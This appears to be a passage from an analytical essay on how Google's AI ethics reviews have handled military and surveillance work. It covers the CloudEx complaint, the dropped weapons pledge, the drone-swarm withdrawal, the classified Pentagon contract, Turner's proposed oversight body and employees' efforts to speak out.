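In August 2025, a former employee filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that Google had broken the Principles in a much smaller piece of work and had misled investors by acting against its published policies. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the internal documents attached to it.

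In July 2024 someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google Cloud for technical support to help Google's Gemini model identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint identifies as a military contractor. Google staff suggested solutions and ran internal tests, and the customer eventually reported that the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the work to Gaza but cites no specific evidence.

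Google denied violating the Principles. It said it had given standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. Google's video-analysis service charged 15 cents a minute to track objects after 1,000 free minutes. At that rate, $200 would pay for analyzing about 22 hours of footage, enough to test a system but hardly enough to run a large surveillance operation. Gemini's prices may have differed. But the Principles' entry on weapons made no exception for small accounts.

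An account this small is poor evidence that Google put revenue first, although the company might have hoped for more business later. The case does show a gap in the review process. Reviewers assessed products and deals, but a support request could raise the same questions long after a sale. The Washington Post had earlier found more direct evidence of commercial pressure. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, a Google employee warned colleagues that Israel's Ministry of Defense might turn to Amazon if they did not approve its requests for more AI capacity.

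### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The public learned of Google's refusals mainly from the company's announcements, progress reports and interviews with named managers. It learned of Bard, Nimbus and the CloudEx request from leaked documents and employees, most of them anonymous. A company has good reason to publicise decisions that make it look principled, but few employees would risk their jobs to tell a reporter that a review had gone well. Neither the company nor its employees have much reason to describe a routine case in which reviewers asked for extra tests and the team ran them.

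Counting the known cases cannot give an estimate of how often commercial pressure prevailed. Google was completing more than 500 reviews a year by 2023, and outsiders know the details of only a handful. The known cases also leave out projects that nobody reviewed. In April 2023 two employees told Bloomberg that reviews were still "almost entirely voluntary", except for those on research papers, Cloud products and deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google never published yearly totals, which would have helped with both problems.

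Evidence deserves extra weight when it goes against the interests of whoever supplies it. The former employee who complained about CloudEx had taken several projects through Google's ordinary ethics review process and still called it "robust". Google admitted that it lacked some of the certifications for JEDI, even though it could have cited only the Principles.

### Gebru, Mitchell and the safety of dissent

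Outsiders' knowledge also depends on whether employees feel able to object. Google forced out Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The two had led its Ethical AI research team. Their dispute with Google is relevant to the risks of criticising a technology that the company wanted to use, but it began in the company's publication review, so it is not evidence of how AI Principles reviewers decided cases.

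The paper warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the authors had submitted it to a conference before completing the internal review, VentureBeat reported. According to Fortune (2020), he said reviewers from several parts of the company had found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research". He also said that Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that the company had accepted her resignation.

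According to NDTV, Gebru said Google fired her after she refused to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to negotiate. In Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, she described her dismissal as a message to other employees not to speak up. Gebru and Google disagree about the quality of the paper and whether she resigned.

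Google investigated her departure but declined to say what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). On 18 February 2021 the company brought its responsible AI research teams together under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). The next day Dean apologised for how he had handled the departure and promised to clarify the approval process for papers. He also said that human resources staff would review "sensitive" exits, that Google would more than double its staff working on employee retention, and that diversity efforts would count in senior executives' performance evaluations, CNN reported.

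Google dismissed Mitchell the same day. According to The National, it accused her of violating its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. The New York Times reported that she had saved work emails to a personal Google Drive account. Google may have had separate grounds for dismissing her, but the timing undercut Dean's apology.

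In May 2021 Croak promised to double the AI ethics research staff. Alex Hanna, who left the team in February 2022, told Tech Brew that this "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was continuing to expand its responsible AI teams.

Another dispute over publication suggests that the changes had not resolved the problem. In January 2022 Google's reviewers asked El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, to substantially change a paper on the security and privacy risks of very large models. He refused, published it through the École Polytechnique, and resigned the next year, citing "research censorship" as one reason. Nyalleng Moorosi, another former researcher, told Bloomberg that after Gebru and Mitchell left, it was "a scary time" to work on ethical AI because the job involved telling colleagues that a product was not ready. The two reviewers who advised against releasing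 Bard did so despite these examples.

### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

In January 2024, less than a year after the Bard launch, Wired reported that Google was breaking up the Responsible Innovation team. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Gennai left suddenly, and Google moved 90 percent of her team to trust and safety, a group within its global affairs division. Employees questioned whether Google could still meet its commitment to responsible AI.

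Most of the reviewers therefore still had jobs at Google, and a larger safety group might have given them more influence over products. But they had lost their founder and their separate team, and Walker, who had told the executive council to "get in line" over Bard, ran the division they joined. The former employee interviewed by Fox Business said that after Google folded the team into compliance and trust and safety, its risk assessments focused on how a model might harm Google's business instead of how it might affect users. Google called this account inaccurate.

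## Do the reviews still restrain Google since it dropped its weapons pledge?

Google changed the rules its reviewers applied about a year after it began breaking up the Responsible Innovation team. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, announced a new version of the AI Principles. It replaced the list of excluded applications with a general test, under which Google would develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks.

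### From exclusions to a weighing test

Google had used almost the same test in 2018, so the important change in 2025 was that it dropped the excluded categories. Until then, a project had to fall outside those categories and also have benefits that exceeded its risks by a wide margin.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if their principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No separate rule |
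| Surveillance | Excluded if it violated internationally accepted norms | No separate rule |
| International law and human rights | Excluded if a technology's purpose conflicted with widely accepted principles | A commitment to use oversight and due diligence to align the work with such principles |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits should substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |

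Reviewers applying an exclusion have to classify a project, but to apply a weighing test they have to estimate its effects. Suppose a defence ministry wants software that selects targets more accurately than its soldiers do. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer who concluded that the software directly facilitated injury could reject the project without considering how many civilian lives the ministry expected it to save. Under the 2025 text, those lives count as a benefit, so the reviewer has to estimate their number, probably with figures from the customer or from the sales team that wants the deal.

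Exclusions have faults too. They can rule out useful work, and executives who want a contract can dispute whether a project falls into an excluded category, as they could with the words "principal purpose". But under a weighing test they can dispute every estimate as well, and the Principles do not define "substantially". The extra risk of a sale by Google also looks small if rivals will sell the customer a similar system anyway. Google had told reviewers to consider this in 2018, but at that time the argument could not justify a project on the excluded list.

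Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons for the change. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose, so the old entry on weapons might hardly have applied to it. The second explains why Google wanted more government work, but not why it needed to drop every specific limit on that work. For example, it could have allowed missile defence and still excluded weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval. Wagner had asked companies for a stable list of standards, and Google showed that it could abandon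 its list without anyone else's consent.

### The drone-swarm contest

Google's reviewers could still stop a military project, or at least help to stop one, after the company dropped its weapons pledge. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its submission was among the successful ones, but on 11 February Google told the government that it was pulling out. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), though Google officially cited "resourcing".

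The official reason might also be true, and the review may not have caused the withdrawal. But unlike the decisions on facial recognition and credit scoring, the withdrawal earned Google no public credit, so publicity is an unlikely motive. Google may have given a neutral reason to avoid telling the Pentagon that it had ethical objections. If it gives neutral reasons for other refusals too, the public record understates how often reviewers succeed.

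It is unclear who carried out the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers made the decision or only advised the executives who did. Google Cloud's deals committee would once have been the obvious candidate, but it may no longer exist in the same form. The review also appears to have started late, or at least finished late, since Google had already submitted its proposal. And refusing cost little for a company of Google's size, which could have won at most $100 million.

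### The classified contract

Less than eleven weeks later, on Monday 27 April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company had amended an existing contract and that the deal included API access to its systems. Many details are unclear, including whether any ethics body assessed the agreement.

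The contract is best known for permitting the use of Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", which Breese reports includes mission planning and weapons targeting. The limits under such terms depend on legislation and on how the government's own lawyers read it. The contract also includes language about what the Pentagon "should not" do with the technology, but Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who later resigned over the deal, argues that this language is not binding.

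More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that they wanted Google to "reject any classified workloads" because they saw no other way to guarantee that the company would not become associated with serious harm. Their demand was broader than the 2018 exclusions. Turner signed the letter but thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit, though better than none.

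A staff protest led Google to give up Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company signed. Its competitors' choices probably made refusal harder. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Some Pentagon officials were also reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, The New York Times had reported in March.

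The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. In the drone contest, the Pentagon had described what it wanted to build, so reviewers could assess that. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon could choose the uses later. A company could therefore refuse to enter a contest for autonomous drones and still supply a model that helped someone else build them. Whether Google's contract would allow this in practice depends on technical arrangements and legal limits that outsiders cannot see.

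### Google's account of its safeguards

Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind executive, has defended the company's "robust process" for vetting its work. In the 2025 rewrite, Google withdrew the specific promises about weapons and surveillance that it had made in 2018. Hassabis still said in an interview afterward that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may have meant that Google held the same values and had always weighed benefits against risks.

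Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes the current procedures in more detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models. Applications built on those models go through central reviews by risk experts and through forums for particular kinds of product. The AGI Futures Council, which consists of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

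Outsiders have a clearer role in testing models than they had in the AI Principles reviews. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. It also published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. These steps partly address the complaint that Google's own staff judged everything.

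These evaluators study what a model can do, but the risk of a military contract also depends on what the customer will do with the model. Google describes its governance forums as dealing with launches and long-term AGI policy, without mentioning customer contracts. Selling an existing model to a new customer might not involve a launch. The Cloud deals committee used to examine this kind of risk, at least for custom systems, and the drone review suggests that somebody at Google still does. But the company has not explained how that work fits into the new system.

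### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his campaign of several months inside the company, which ended when he left on 9 June 2026. He points out that Google DeepMind had made its own promises. According to Hassabis, the terms of its 2014 sale to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018, Google DeepMind also pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

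In July 2026, Turner argued that any-lawful-use terms prevent Google from judging whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, because the Pentagon need not disclose what it does with the model. Google would not be told if a commander used Gemini to plan a strike. Turner accepted that the drone withdrawal showed the review had some power to stop projects. But he argued that even reviewers who blocked every obvious weapons contract would have nothing to detect in a contract that did not specify its uses.

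The argument is more convincing about what happens after a deal than before it. Before signing, reviewers could estimate how the Pentagon would probably use a general-purpose model, and they could treat their uncertainty as a reason to refuse. After signing, they could not check that estimate if the Pentagon kept its uses secret. Google had foreseen a similar lack of visibility under Project Nimbus. Turner guesses that the Pentagon will run Gemini on isolated military servers, where Google's staff could not monitor it. Google's reference to API access is compatible with both that arrangement and one that Google could monitor.

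Hassabis has defended military work as part of helping democratic governments compete. Turner replied that a company can work with a government and still restrict what it supplies. He also questioned Hassabis's preference for personal trust over formal controls. Hassabis had told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" when safety issues arose, but Turner could find no binding concession in the Pentagon deal that came from having that seat.

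This is one participant's account, and Turner had campaigned for a particular outcome. He also infers much of what senior people did from the result. For example, he guesses that Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, never threatened to resign over the contract, because he thinks such a threat would have secured some binding limits. Executives may have won concessions that Turner did not know about, or pressed for them and failed. Dean left in August 2026 to co-found an AI research company. Fortune (2026) reported his comment that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that might not be purely in a company's financial interests. There is no public sign that the Pentagon deal prompted his departure.

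### A review body that could not block contracts

Before Google signed, Turner had offered it an alternative in a 25-page proposal, which he sent to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis directed him to senior policy staff. Turner says more junior employees discussed the proposal with him, but that the senior staff never gave him an answer. He later published a version for any AI company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

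Turner proposed two limits on how governments could use the company's AI. They could not use it in systems that select and attack targets unless a person exercised appropriate control over each attack. They also could not use it to profile individuals from bulk data without specific grounds for investigating those people, with some exceptions for armed conflict. If a customer insisted on terms allowing any lawful use, the company would require access to the legal analysis behind the intended uses.

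A body of seven senior employees would check contracts against these limits. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that worked with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of armed conflict. The body would normally have ten working days to review a sensitive contract before the company could proceed.

The body could not veto a deal. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to order changes or explain in writing why the company should go ahead. A yearly report to AI staff would state how many times executives overrode its findings. Executives would also have to give those staff 30 days' notice before changing the body's remit, and disclose any unresolved findings, making it harder to dismantle the body quietly.

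Formally, these reviewers would have less power than Google's executive council, which could stop a project. Turner was relying on executives being reluctant to overrule their own experts if colleagues could see how often they did it. His plan would also produce one of the figures missing from Google's reports. But the public might not see it, because the report would go to staff and legal privilege would protect the body's deliberations. Critics who wanted outside oversight would get only a neutral auditor to verify how customers used the technology.

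Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. His proposal could therefore have restrained Google only if executives had been willing to lose the contract, and that was in doubt.

### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In August 2026 Google was preparing to move another group of specialists, a team of roughly 90 people responsible for AI safety and responsibility work, from Google DeepMind to the global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the move was due in early September. It would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy staff. Employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, employees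 also feared losing access.

Google had argued for the opposite arrangement two years earlier. In *Building for our AI future*, it said it was moving responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If being closer helped those teams find problems in 2024, the new arrangement would presumably make problems harder to find.

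There is a reasonable case for moving safety staff out of a laboratory, since they would no longer answer to the managers who want to release its models. But an independent risk department would give them that independence more convincingly than global affairs, which has to stay on good terms with governments, including some that are Google's customers. It is unclear whether the 90-person team helped review military contracts. The danger employees described mainly concerned the testing of new models, where outside evaluators now provide some check.

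### Can employees report a failed review?

In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London challenged a contract clause that banned them for life from disparaging the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that they were concerned the clause could suppress warnings about AI safety. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that dozens joined an internal discussion of it. One employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people even if Google could not enforce it.

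Sofia Liguori, the engineer who had accused the company of avoiding the subject of Project Nimbus, had first tried to object internally. Breese reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. She then shared news articles in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. She decided to leave because of the Pentagon deal and formally resigned on 20 October 2026. She spoke publicly despite the clause, though she said the risk of a lawsuit from Google was "different" from the risk of losing her job, which she had been prepared to accept.

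In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google also changed the terms for new employees, while researchers kept demanding changes to the older contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The assurance should make it easier for former reviewers to describe what they saw, but it is less secure than an amended contract. It also does not protect current employees, who are most likely to know about a decision while outsiders could still influence it.

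British whistleblowing law fills only part of the gap. It protects certain disclosures about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health and safety. Overruling an ethics reviewer may involve none of these, because the AI Principles are Google's own policy. An employee with good evidence that a review had failed could therefore still be unsure of legal protection for disclosing it.

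Some of the London staff want to restrain Google more directly. According to Fortune, 98 percent of Communication Workers Union members who voted at Google DeepMind supported a bid for union recognition in a ballot reported in May. As of 1 December, a wider vote was approaching on whether the union should represent all 1,200 employees at the London office. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that organisers want a collective agreement allowing staff to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or surveillance. Engineers could then refuse to work on such a contract even if Google's reviewers had approved it or had never seen it.
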